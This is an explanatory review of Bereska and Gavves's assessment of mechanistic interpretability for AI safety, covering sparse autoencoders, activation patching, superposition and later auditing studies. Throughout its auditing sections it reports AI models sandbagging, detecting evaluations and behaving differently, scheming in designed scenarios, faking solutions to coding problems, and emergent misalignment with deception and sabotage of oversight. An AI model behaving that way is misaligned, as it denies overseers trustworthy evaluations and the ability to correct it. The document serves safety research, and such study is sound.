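# Leonard Bereska's assessment of mechanistic interpretability's benefits and risks for AI safety

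## The review and the kind of understanding it assesses

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to reverse engineer neural networks. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights. An automatic training process sets these weights, so a developer can look at every one and still not know why the network produces a given output. Researchers want to turn the weights into a causal account that people can understand, roughly as an engineer might recover readable source code from a finished program. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, Bereska and Gavves (2024) argue that such an account could help prevent catastrophic outcomes as AI systems become more powerful. But they also say that nobody has yet shown the methods to work at the scale of real-world systems, that the research carries its own risks, and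 that it needs other safety research alongside it.

Leonard Bereska is an AI safety researcher who studied physics at Heidelberg, began doctoral work at the University of Amsterdam in October 2021 and co-founded the AI Safety Initiative Amsterdam. Bereska's doctoral thesis shares the review's main title, so the assessment comes from someone who works in the field. Bereska and Efstratios Gavves, of the same university, posted the review on the preprint server arXiv in April 2024. They revised it in July and August, and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* accepted it that year.

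### Four kinds of interpretability

Bereska and Gavves sort the ways of explaining an AI system by how far inside the system a researcher looks.

In behavioural interpretability, a researcher treats the model as a black box and compares inputs with outputs, for example by changing one word of a sentence and checking whether the answer changes. This works on almost any model, including one whose owner keeps its internals secret, but it does not show how the model arrived at the answer.

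Attributional interpretability traces an output back to the parts of the input that contributed most to it. It usually relies on gradients, which measure how much the output would change if part of the input changed slightly. Raw gradients can vary sharply with tiny changes to the input, so common techniques average many of them. The result can expose a bias, such as a model's reliance on a detail it should ignore, but it doesn't explain the structure between input and output.

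Concept-based interpretability examines a model's internals from the top down. Researchers start with a concept that people already have and look for it in the model's activations, the numbers that its neurons output while it processes an input. They often train a probe, a small classifier that tries to detect the concept from the activations. McGrath and colleagues used probes to study how AlphaZero, a game-playing system, acquired chess knowledge. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network, but not that the network uses it.

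Mechanistic interpretability studies a neural network from the bottom up, starting with its components and the connections between them. Researchers use causal methods, changing something inside the network and observing the effect on the output. They aim to specify the whole computation, "potentially in a format as explicit as pseudocode" (a plain outline of a program).

The border between mechanistic interpretability and concept-based work is not sharp. Concept-based researchers also intervene on models, for instance by amplifying the activation pattern that corresponds to honesty, and Bereska and Gavves want more work that combines top-down and bottom-up analysis. They say mechanistic interpretability differs mainly in its ambition to reverse engineer everything and its strong motivation towards AI safety. This distinction relies heavily on complete reverse engineering, which in 2024 researchers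 had achieved only for very small networks.

### Features, circuits and superposition

Specifying a computation requires knowing its parts. Neurons were the obvious candidates, but many are what researchers call polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, such as images of cats and images of cars. If each neuron stood for one concept instead, describing every neuron and its connections would be enough to understand the network.

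Bereska and Gavves therefore take the feature as the basic unit, defining it as a part of a network's representation that can't be decomposed into simpler independent factors. In most current work, a feature is a direction in activation space, meaning a particular combination of neuron activations. The definition deliberately doesn't require that people be able to understand the feature. Adversarial examples are inputs with changes that are too small for a person to notice but that still fool a network. They may exploit patterns that the network uses but that mean nothing to people, and more capable models may rely on more such patterns. The definition is probably the right one for describing what networks do, but a researcher could split a network correctly into its features and end up with parts that no one can name.

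A circuit is a part of the network, made of features and the weights connecting them, that carries out an identifiable computation. One well-studied kind, the induction circuit, continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues proposed an explanation for why neurons are polysemantic. A layer with *n* neurons has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of directions at *almost* right angles grows exponentially with *n*. A network can use these directions to encode more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. The features then overlap and interfere slightly with one another. The benefit outweighs this interference when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because overlapping features are then seldom active at the same time.

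The toy model behind this idea is small enough to write down. It takes a list of features **x**, say five of them, and squeezes it into a shorter list **h** of two numbers:

**h** = *W***x**

It then tries to recover the original five:

**x′** = ReLU(*W*ᵀ**h** + **b**)

Here *W* is a table of weights, *W*ᵀ is that table with rows and columns swapped, **b** is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Training minimises the squared difference between **x** and **x′**, with important features counting for more. As the features become sparser, training packs more of them into the same two neurons at nearly right angles. ReLU removes much of the small interference that the overlap causes.

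In a toy model the researcher chooses the features and knows what they are. In a real network someone has to find them, and the main tool for this when the review appeared was the sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. It turns an activation vector **x** of *N* numbers into a longer list **z**, in which most entries are zero, and then rebuilds **x** by adding up dictionary directions, each multiplied by its entry in **z**. Training minimises

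‖**x** − **x′**‖² + λ‖**z**‖₁

The left-hand term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations. The right-hand term penalises the total size of the entries in **z**, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the strength of this penalty. The formula doesn't reward the autoencoder for finding features that the network actually computes with or that make sense to a person, so researchers have to check for both separately.

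The review treats superposition as a hypothesis about networks in general and gives no way to measure it in a real one. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) supplied a measure in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They run a sparse autoencoder on a layer and compute each feature's share *p* of the total activation. The Shannon entropy of these shares, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, is high when many features share the activation evenly and low when a few dominate. The number of "effective features" is *F* = *e*ᴴ, and superposition is the ratio of *F* to the number of neurons. For example, if two neurons encode four features with equal shares, *F* is 4 and the ratio is 2. If a single feature took nearly all the activation, *F* would fall towards 1. A ratio above 1 means the layer holds more features than it can store without interference.

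In toy models, where the true amount of superposition is known, the measure had a 0.94 correlation with that amount. In a real network, its accuracy depends on how good the autoencoder is.

### Activation patching

A sparse autoencoder is an observational tool, so it can provide evidence that a feature is present while the model produces an answer, but not that the feature causes the answer. To test for causation, researchers use activation patching, in which they replace an internal activation with one from another run and see whether the output changes.

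In the review's illustration, a language model completes two prompts about places. The "clean" prompt leads it to "Rome". The "corrupted" prompt is as similar as possible but differs in the detail that decides the city, and leads to "Paris". The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save its internal activations.
2. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and note that it answers "Paris".
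3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen point in the network overwrite the activation with the saved one from the clean run.
4. Compare the outputs. If the answer has changed from "Paris" to "Rome", the chosen activation carries information that determines the city.

Because the prompts are so similar, whatever the model does to parse the sentence, or to register that a city should come next, it does in both runs, so those parts of the computation cannot explain the change. Researchers usually measure the difference between the model's internal scores for the two answers, rather than just checking which word it outputs. This lets them detect components that push towards "Rome" too weakly to change the output, and components that push against it.

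What the result means depends on the direction of the patch. Suppose that either of two components, A or B, is enough to produce "Rome". Copying A's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, which makes A *sufficient*. Copying A's corrupted activation into the clean run does nothing, because B still does the job, so A is not *necessary*. Now suppose instead that the model needs both. Restoring A alone in the corrupted run achieves nothing, while corrupting A alone in the clean run destroys the answer. Patching from clean to corrupted therefore tests sufficiency, and patching from corrupted to clean tests necessity. (The main text of the review has it this way round. A figure caption in the August version disagrees, and the logic of the two cases favours the main text.)

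Bereska and Gavves list several ways a researcher can be misled. Overwriting an activation with zeros or random noise, instead of a value from another run, may push the network into a state it never enters in normal use, where almost any behaviour breaks. When a researcher disables an important component, later ones can compensate, so the disabled component looks dispensable. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Even a clean result applies only to the kind of prompt tested. The change from "Paris" to "Rome" shows that a particular component matters to the answer, but not how that component arrives at a city or what else it does.

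### Comprehensive and partial understanding

Bereska and Gavves separate comprehensive from partial interpretability because locating a part of a model does not explain the whole. Comprehensive understanding explains all of a model's behaviour in depth, while partial understanding explains some of it.

In 2024, comprehensive understanding existed only for toy models. The best-known case is a small transformer (the type of network behind modern language models) that learned modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 makes 2. Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm it had learned. Their account was useful beyond that one model, because Varma and colleagues built on it to explain grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and much later, often abruptly, learns the general rule.

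Researchers had explained narrow behaviours in larger language models, but not how any of these models works as a whole. In GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, Wang and colleagues traced the circuit that identifies who receives something in a sentence about two people. Others analysed how models select "a" or "an", determine which of two numbers is greater, or format documentation for Python code. Lieberum and colleagues applied circuit analysis to Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, but only to study how it answers multiple-choice questions.

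The later measurements give a reason to be careful about extrapolating from the toy models. Bereska and colleagues found little or no superposition in networks trained on algorithmic tasks, probably because the inputs to these tasks are not sparse. These networks had about as many effective features as neurons, or fewer. If the same is true of the toy models that researchers have fully reverse engineered, then one of the main obstacles to comprehensive understanding was weak or absent in those models.

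The kind of understanding a proposal needs matters a good deal for safety. Finding and erasing one dangerous piece of knowledge might require only a partial account of the model, while proving that the model contains nothing dangerous would require a nearly comprehensive one.

### How to read the safety section

The review's discussion of safety benefits mostly surveys other people's proposals. Interpretability "could" speed up safety research and "may" help researchers anticipate new capabilities. It "could" also improve the detection of deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its trainers' goals while pursuing others. Nearly all of these statements come with a citation, and the cited works range from experiments, such as those in which Meng and colleagues located and edited facts inside a language model, to proposals such as "microscope AI", the idea of extracting a model's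 knowledge of the world without ever letting the model act. The same cautious verbs introduce both kinds of work, so the list is better read as a set of possible benefits than as a set of findings.

The authors make a few claims of their own. They say, without a citation, that understanding and control are intertwined and that better understanding can lead to better control. They cite their own 2023 paper on "taming simulators" when they discuss simulated agents, which are characters with their own goals that a text-predicting model may imitate. Bereska lists that paper among his publications.

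Bereska and Gavves take their clearest positions in their recommendations for the field. They want researchers to combine methods, for example by checking sparse autoencoder results against activation patching, and to treat interpretability as one part of a balanced portfolio of safety research. They also want standards for judging explanations and methods. An explanation should hold for inputs unlike those used to develop it, and a method should be able to find or remove a trojan, a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a model during training and that a particular input triggers. Researchers should also replace parts of a network with their reverse-engineered equivalents and check whether the network still behaves the same.

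Researchers have been slow to act on the call for standards. In 2026, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues wrote in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that the field still had no standardised system for auditing experiments. They cited two papers that reached conflicting conclusions about the same behaviour. A third study later found that both were partly correct but could not be compared because their methods were inconsistent.

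The review's safety section changed between versions. In April 2024, the passages on internal world models and simulated agents were in the section on core concepts rather than the safety section. An internal world model is a representation of the outside world that forms inside a network as it learns to predict text. The authors take from Wentworth the hope that one might find human values represented there and direct the system towards them. The April text described this as perhaps "the most trivial way" to achieve alignment. The authors later moved the passage into the safety section, where the phrase became "a trivial way". The discussion of systemic risks, which is the review's broadest warning, first appears in the August version, along with the argument for a balanced portfolio.

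## How understanding a model could help to audit and correct it

Bereska and Gavves list many ways interpretability could make AI safer, but they don't join them into a single argument. Most of them depend on the same four assumptions. The list below is a reconstruction and doesn't use their wording.

1. Good behaviour under test doesn't settle what a model is aiming at.
2. If a model has hidden aims or deceives people, its internals carry traces of this.
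3. Researchers can build tools that find the traces.
4. Researchers can then change what they have found without breaking the rest of the model.

An auditor could work without the last assumption, since finding a problem may be reason enough not to release a model. A developer who wants to repair the model needs all four assumptions, unless there is a way to repair it without the search.

### Predicting what a model will do

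The most modest benefit on the list is better information. Some abilities appear suddenly during training, and if such an ability depends on a circuit, researchers who watch the circuit form might be able to predict it. Olsson and colleagues had already linked the formation of induction circuits to a distinct stage of training, when language models become able to learn a task from their prompt. But they made this link after the ability had appeared, and forecasting one that nobody has yet seen is harder.

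Bereska and Gavves also hope that interpretability could provide concrete evidence for theories of misalignment. One such theory concerns mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a model that contains an optimiser with its own goals. Finding such an optimiser in a real model would show that mesa-optimisation can occur in practice.

Researchers can test whether looking inside a model helps predict its behaviour. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected unexpected behaviours of language models and explained them by editing the prompt and checking whether the behaviour changed. They then asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Agents with tools for reading the model's activations did no better than agents that only read the transcript. This is a poor result for current tools, although the study covered everyday oddities rather than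 behaviour that a model is hiding.

### What good behaviour leaves open

A deceptively aligned model would pass behavioural tests because passing them would serve its purposes. This case was still hypothetical in 2024, when Bereska and Gavves acknowledged that there was little evidence of deception emerging by itself in models, apart from sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

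*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) summarises more recent experiments in which leading models recognised that they were being evaluated, behaved differently as a result, and could lower their performance to match a weaker system. Some models also schemed, but only in scenarios that researchers had designed for the purpose.

Anthropic's safety tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 were hard to interpret because the model's behaviour depended on signs that it was in a test, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The researchers found a steering vector (a direction that they could add to the model's activations) that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and then tested the model again. Partial interpretability was useful here, because they didn't need to explain how the awareness worked.

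Evidence as well as theory now supports the claim that behavioural tests can mislead. But crafted scenarios can't establish the much stronger claim that today's models have stable hidden aims.

### Trojans as a stand-in for deception

To measure whether a tool detects deception, researchers need models they know to be deceptive. Bereska and Gavves propose trojans as a proxy. Researchers plant the trojan themselves, so they can check the tool's results against what they know is there. Ordinary testing is likely to miss the trojan because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

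The authors name two differences between trojans and real deceptive alignment. First, a trojan simulates *outer* misalignment, in which the training signal itself was bad and the model learned what it taught. Deceptive alignment is a kind of *inner* misalignment, in which a model appears to accept the objective its trainers specified but pursues another. Second, a trojan's trigger usually changes the model's behaviour at once, whereas deception can be subtle and gradual and may at first be entirely internal.

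Planting a behaviour may also make it unusually easy to find. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that Minder and colleagues showed that fine-tuning (a short round of further training) on a narrow topic changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. Misalignment that developed over all of training might be spread across more of the representations. Hubinger and colleagues trained probes that detect when a trojaned model switches to its planted behaviour, which is good evidence that planted behaviours leave traces but weaker evidence about deception that nobody planted.

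### What audits have found

Bereska and Gavves envision checks at every stage of a model's development. Before training, developers could design the model to be easier to interpret. During training, they could watch for early signs of misalignment and try to shift the model away from it. After training, they could check the finished model for dishonesty and deception. Most auditing experiments concern this last stage.

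In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, then had four teams who didn't know the objective investigate the model with different techniques. Three teams found it. People can do this task only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore gave the task to an AI agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools. The agent found the objective 13% of the time, or 42% when the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings.

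A game with one model can't show which tools work in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B, which anyone can download. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of faking solutions to impossible programming problems. The researchers instilled each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it or on documents that describe it. They then used two kinds of further training to make the models resist confessing.

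The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It questioned a target model at length, then made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers repeated this 16 times for each model and each set of tools.

With only an ordinary chat interface, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% without examining the target's internals. It used another model to write many varied openings of plain text for the target to continue. The continuations sometimes revealed what the target would hide in conversation.

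Tools that read or alter the target's internals did worse, and their value depended on how the target had been trained. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average for any type of model.

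The averages don't show some real successes. One set of models was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. The investigator found this in 1 of 16 runs by chatting with the models, and in 8 of 16 when it saw sparse autoencoder features related to AI governance and criticism of government. But it succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with each of two of the text-based tools.

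In another case, the autoencoder revealed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. This feature was directly relevant to the hidden habit of faking solutions, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and didn't form the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator might have, so the ranking of tools could change as agents improve.

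Taylor and colleagues set auditors the harder task of telling sandbagging models, which hide their true capabilities during evaluation, from harmless ones. A red team prepared five models. Two were sandbagging, and three were harmless but had odd habits that could arouse suspicion. A blue team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to tell them apart using transcripts, prompts and probes for deception. It classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three harmless models. The probes detected a sandbagging model but also raised false alarms, and the team found their results hard to trust. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, the team classified two of the five correctly. The red team had trained its models specifically to fool auditors, so accidental sandbagging may be easier to catch.

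More encouragingly, the same study found that training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer from the evaluation restored its full performance. This worked for every sandbagging model. It sometimes improved harmless models too, so it was a poor way to detect sandbagging, but a developer could have used it to repair the sandbagging models without knowing which they were. Taylor and colleagues warn that models made to sandbag artificially may be easier to restore than models that sandbag of their own accord.

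### Does locating a fact help anyone edit it?

The review's main example of correction is the locating and erasing of sensitive information. It relies on work by Meng and colleagues, who used a relative of activation patching called causal tracing. They take a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", add random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle", and then restore the original activation at one place in the network:

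tracing effect = *p*(Seattle | noised prompt, restored activation) − *p*(Seattle | noised prompt)

In this example, the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923 normally and 0.001 after the noise. If restoring the model's original activity at one place brings back much of the lost probability, that place seems to hold the fact. Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, then makes a small change to the weights of a layer that tracing showed to be important on average.

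The year before the review, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the link between the two steps in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, and edited each fact at various layers. They found almost no relation between a layer's tracing effect and the success of editing there, although a strong relation would be expected if editing works best where a fact is stored. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. ROME worked well at nearly every layer, including layers where tracing suggested that the fact was not stored.

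One possible objection is that if edits succeed almost everywhere, location has little variation in success to explain. Hase and colleagues also tried four other versions of the editing task. Tracing results did relate to success in the version designed to resemble tracing most closely, but even there, always editing the same early-to-middle layer worked better than using tracing results to choose a layer.

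Wang and Veitch (2025) found the same problem in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*. They worked with a language model that has 1,024 attention heads, the components that move information between words. They used probes to select the 16 heads that seemed most closely tied to truthfulness. The best possible edit to those heads made the model about as truthful as retraining the whole model did, but the best edits to 16 random heads often worked just as well. The edit's success was therefore weak evidence that truthfulness resides in the selected heads. They also tried editing 24 heads one at a time. Editing any one of five of these was enough, and none of the five had stood out in the probing.

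Bereska and Gavves recommend targeted editing as one way to test an explanation, and cite Hase and colleagues as an example. A successful edit shows that changing one part of a model can alter a behaviour, but it is little evidence that the behaviour is located there.

Better localisation can still lead to better edits. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) confirmed that localisation methods which track only the model's output are often no better than updating the entire model. They then looked for the layers that look up a fact, rather than those that later extract it and turn it into an answer. For athletes, these were the layers where a probe's accuracy at identifying the person's sport rose sharply. Edits to these layers held up better when the researchers asked about the fact in a multiple-choice format, and when they retrained the model on half of the erased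 facts to see whether the other half came back. Editing only the extraction step leaves the fact in the model, where another route may reach it.

Early editing methods also substantially damaged models' general abilities. Barez and colleagues report that newer methods have largely reduced this damage, though more precise editing is also easier to misuse. The assumption that researchers can change one thing and leave the rest alone is better supported than it was in 2024, at least for single facts and narrow topics. But an aim or a disposition to deceive may be stored very differently.

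### Persona features

OpenAI's research on emergent misalignment comes closer to that harder case. Betley and colleagues had found that OpenAI's language model GPT-4o gave malicious answers on many subjects after fine-tuning on code with deliberate security holes. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by fine-tuning models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other topics. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on incorrect car advice suggested robbing a bank.

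To find out what had changed inside the model, they compared it before and after fine-tuning:

1. They ran both versions on the same 44 prompts and recorded how active each of 2.1 million sparse autoencoder features was.
2. They ranked the features by how much their activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
3. They added each feature's direction to the original model's activations to see whether it began to misbehave, and subtracted it in the fine-tuned models to see whether they stopped.
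4. They read the texts on which the most effective features were most active.

Ten features stood out. The most powerful is active on the speech of morally questionable characters, so the researchers call it the "toxic persona" feature. Several of the others relate to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns to imitate many characters from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give it, along with the rest of their behaviour. These characters resemble the simulated agents that Bereska and Gavves describe, so here interpretability gives a theory some concrete support.

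The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. When the researchers mixed good and bad training examples, misaligned answers appeared only after the share of bad examples reached a threshold somewhere between 25% and 75%. The feature's activity had already risen substantially at 5%, when the misalignment score was still 0%. It also rose in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but other tests showed increased deception and sabotage of oversight.

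The misalignment was easy to reverse. Fine-tuning on 120 examples of secure code reduced the misalignment score of a model trained on insecure code to 0.1%, and the same amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. In OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, Tom Dupré la Tour examined the features that had become less active. The largest drop was in one that resembles ChatGPT's usual helpful tone. Turning it back up brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models without making their answers incoherent.

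Of all the later work, this supports the review's case best, because it covers finding a trace, showing that it affects behaviour and correcting the model. But the researchers already knew what the misbehaviour was and could elicit it easily. Fine-tuning was also brief and narrow, so the misaligned features were likely to be among the most obvious changes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge all of this. When they ranked features without using prompts chosen to reveal misalignment, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. They don't know whether someone could confirm the features' causal role without such prompts. A later paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), refines the comparison by using a second model fine-tuned on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the subject matter cancel out.

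The repair with 120 good examples and the one that restored the sandbagging models both used ordinary training and made no use of the features. In these experiments, interpretability was more useful for detecting and explaining problems than for fixing them.

### The most ambitious uses

Bereska and Gavves also relay three proposals that would need far more understanding than any of these experiments achieved.

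*Microscope AI*, which Hubinger proposed, would extract knowledge from a predictive model that never acts. It requires tools that can extract knowledge in general, including knowledge nobody thought to ask about, in a form people can understand. The model must also remain a predictor. Bereska and Gavves warn that even prompting a model to simulate a superintelligence could cause an agent to form inside it.

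Bereska and Gavves take the idea of *provable guarantees* from Tegmark and Omohundro. Such guarantees would replace testing with mathematical proof that a system stays within certain limits. This would require a description of the network's computation exact enough to reason about, and an equally exact definition of what counts as safe. A partial explanation or an incomplete list of features wouldn't be enough, because the proof wouldn't cover whatever was left out.

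Wentworth's proposal, *retargeting the search*, would direct a model toward human values that it may already represent. It assumes that the model pursues goals through a general search process, with a separable part that specifies the target while the rest finds ways to reach it. Researchers would point that part at the model's own representation of human values. They would need to be able to find both, and the representation would have to be of what people actually value rather than, say, what they tend to approve of. Some researchers have begun looking for search processes inside models, an effort known as "searching for search".

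Even if researchers did all this and the model then behaved well, they would still have to establish that its search now aims at human values, and not at something else that gives the same answers on every test they have tried. Wang and Veitch's results with random heads show that a change in the wrong place can produce the right behaviour.

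## Why the understanding may stay partial

Microscope AI, provable guarantees and retargeting the search would all need a nearly complete account of a model. Bereska and Gavves question whether researchers can get one, because interpretability methods may not scale to the systems people use, and those that do may still leave gaps.

### Scale and completeness

Bereska and Gavves name four ways in which the methods have to scale. They have to work on larger models and on more complex tasks, since explaining how a model plans a piece of software is harder than explaining how it chooses between "a" and "an". They also have to explain a wider range of the model's behaviour, and they can't require too much computing power or too much of researchers' time.

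Progress on one of these can hide a lack of progress on the others. The Chinchilla analysis covered a large model but only one narrow behaviour, while the account of modular addition is complete but describes a network that performs only that task.

*Enumerative safety* is the hope of showing that a model is safe by listing all its features and checking that none is dangerous. This also requires a complete explanation of the model. A tool that explained 95% of what a large model does, with reasonable effort, would be very useful for debugging but not enough for enumerative safety. Bereska and Gavves mention enumerative safety as a reason to want comprehensive explanations, but they don't claim that it is within reach.

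Finding every dangerous feature in a model is hard even with an accurate tool. Suppose a model has 50 dangerous features and a tool has a 99% chance of finding each one, independently. The chance of finding all 50 is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. If the chance for each feature is 90%, the chance of finding them all drops to about 0.5%. Even a complete list could be misleading, because two features that are harmless separately, such as knowledge of toxins and a readiness to follow instructions, may be dangerous together.

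Current tools can fall far short of 90%. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested autoencoders on synthetic data built from known features. Three of the four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, even though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct much of a network's activity from the wrong features. Real networks may be easier or harder to analyze than this synthetic data, but their true features are unknown, so a good reconstruction is little reassurance that the autoencoder has found the right ones.

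### Cherry-picked results and practical tests

Bereska and Gavves also criticise researchers for often resting arguments on a few convincing, hand-picked examples and for testing many techniques mainly on toy models. The review uses Casper's term for this, "streetlight interpretability", which alludes to the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see.

Later work supports the complaint. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that the promising earlier applications each studied a single example in detail, and the rigor of their comparisons with alternatives varied. The researchers tested sparse autoencoders on many probing datasets. The autoencoders sometimes did best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of simpler methods gave no consistent improvement. In *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, the researchers admit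 that promising results initially misled them. Each time they looked hard for a strong simple method to compare against, the improvement disappeared.

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team ran a similar test on detecting when a user intends harm, a task where they expected sparse autoencoders to have an advantage. They trained detectors on the activations of Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's smaller models, using about 4,000 prompts. They tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds, including harmful requests disguised in new ways and harmless requests that looked harmful.

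A linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the activations, was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit its training data. One that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. The linear probe also did worse when it used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activations, so the reconstruction had probably lost information necessary for the task.

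Smith and colleagues don't know why. Perhaps the model has no single concept of harmful intent, and the probe draws on a mixture of many concepts. Or perhaps the model has the concept, but the autoencoder fails to learn it. Either explanation is a problem for enumerative safety, because a list of the concepts the autoencoder learned would have no entry for harmful intent.

After this and similar results elsewhere, the team gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. It didn't abandon the tool, which had helped it notice misleading formatting differences between its harmful and harmless training prompts. The researchers also stress how hard it is to tell whether a flaw in autoencoders is fundamental or fixable.

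In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues offer a way to reconcile the good and bad results. They argue that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on concepts a researcher already has in mind, but are especially good at discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. This is a fair defence of using autoencoders for auditing, but it gives less support to enumerative safety, which also requires knowing when there is nothing left to discover.

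### Human judgement and unfamiliar concepts

Once a tool has found a feature, someone has to decide what it means, usually by reading the inputs that activate it most. Bereska and Gavves note that such judgements are subjective and inconsistent, and that researchers rarely have a correct answer to compare them with. A picture or a set of examples can look meaningful but have no causal connection to what the network does. Large models also have far too many components to inspect by hand.

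Some of a model's features may not correspond to any human concept. Bereska and Gavves relay two opposite predictions about this without choosing between them. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the gap between human concepts and a model's may widen as AI systems develop, which would make models hard to understand even if we could see every internal detail. Hubinger and others suggest that more capable models may instead settle on concepts closer to ours.

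Some recent evidence favours the optimists. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, revisits InceptionV1, an image network in which early researchers found many of their polysemantic neurons. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been easy to interpret. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in its size or training data, 99–100% of them were. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the cases examined had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% still made no sense. (Each case is a neuron's activity in one direction, positive or negative.)

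Cammarata thinks superposition was the wrong explanation for the original polysemantic neurons, and that a neuron instead starts with one meaning and branches out into related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain those letters.

A separate project at Anthropic offers similar evidence. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) report that single neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

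If Cammarata is right, researchers can study many networks directly, without first training an autoencoder to untangle them. But Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on how much weight one gives a neuron's weaker activations. The improvement in InceptionV1 came from better architecture, not greater ability, so it doesn't show that models become more legible as they become more capable. Even a few per cent of the neurons in a large language model is a great many to leave unexplained in an enumerative argument.

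### Networks that change under study

The hydra effect, described earlier, can mislead researchers who use activation patching. Suppose component A adds 3 points to a model's score for the right answer. When a researcher removes A, component B, which had contributed nothing, starts adding 2. The score falls by only 1, so the experiment understates A's contribution by two thirds.

A network that reorganises itself when it loses a part can make measurements misleading, but Bereska and Gavves think the problem is wider. A diagram of such a network's circuit describes only what happens under one set of conditions. A developer who removes the circuit behind a dangerous ability may find that another part of the network takes over.

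Bereska and Gavves add that models adapt to their surroundings. A model that has worked with a user for hours, and has a long record of replies and results in its context, may behave differently from the same model on a short test prompt. They conclude that analyzing the initial model alone can't easily support strong guarantees about its behavior in a complicated environment.

The review also reports the worry that capable models might come to obscure their own internals. Either way, Bereska and Gavves sensibly conclude that researchers should judge a tool by its worst-case performance. Average accuracy is a poor guide if the failures are concentrated in the few models that are concealing something. The sandbagging audit was a test of this kind. A red team trained its models to fool the auditors, and the auditors did badly. Bereska and Gavves observe that techniques often fail even on models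 that nobody has optimised against them.

### Measuring superposition

Bereska and colleagues later ran experiments on superposition, the obstacle that sparse autoencoders are meant to overcome. They used the measure described earlier, the ratio of effective features (*F* = *e*ᴴ) to neurons.

Take four features with unequal shares of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. The entropy is

*H* = 0.5 ln 2 + 0.25 ln 4 + 0.125 ln 8 + 0.125 ln 8 ≈ 1.213

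so *F* is about 3.36, against 4 for equal shares. If the layer has two neurons, the ratio is about 1.68, meaning that the layer carries roughly two thirds more than it could without interference.

To validate the measure, the researchers trained 100 toy models, each of which compressed 20 features into 5 neurons. They varied how sparse the features were, from almost always present to almost always absent. They took reference values for superposition directly from each model's weights, which is possible only in a toy model. Then they trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations and calculated superposition from the autoencoder's output alone, as they would have to in a real network. The 0.94 correlation mentioned earlier is between these two sets of values.

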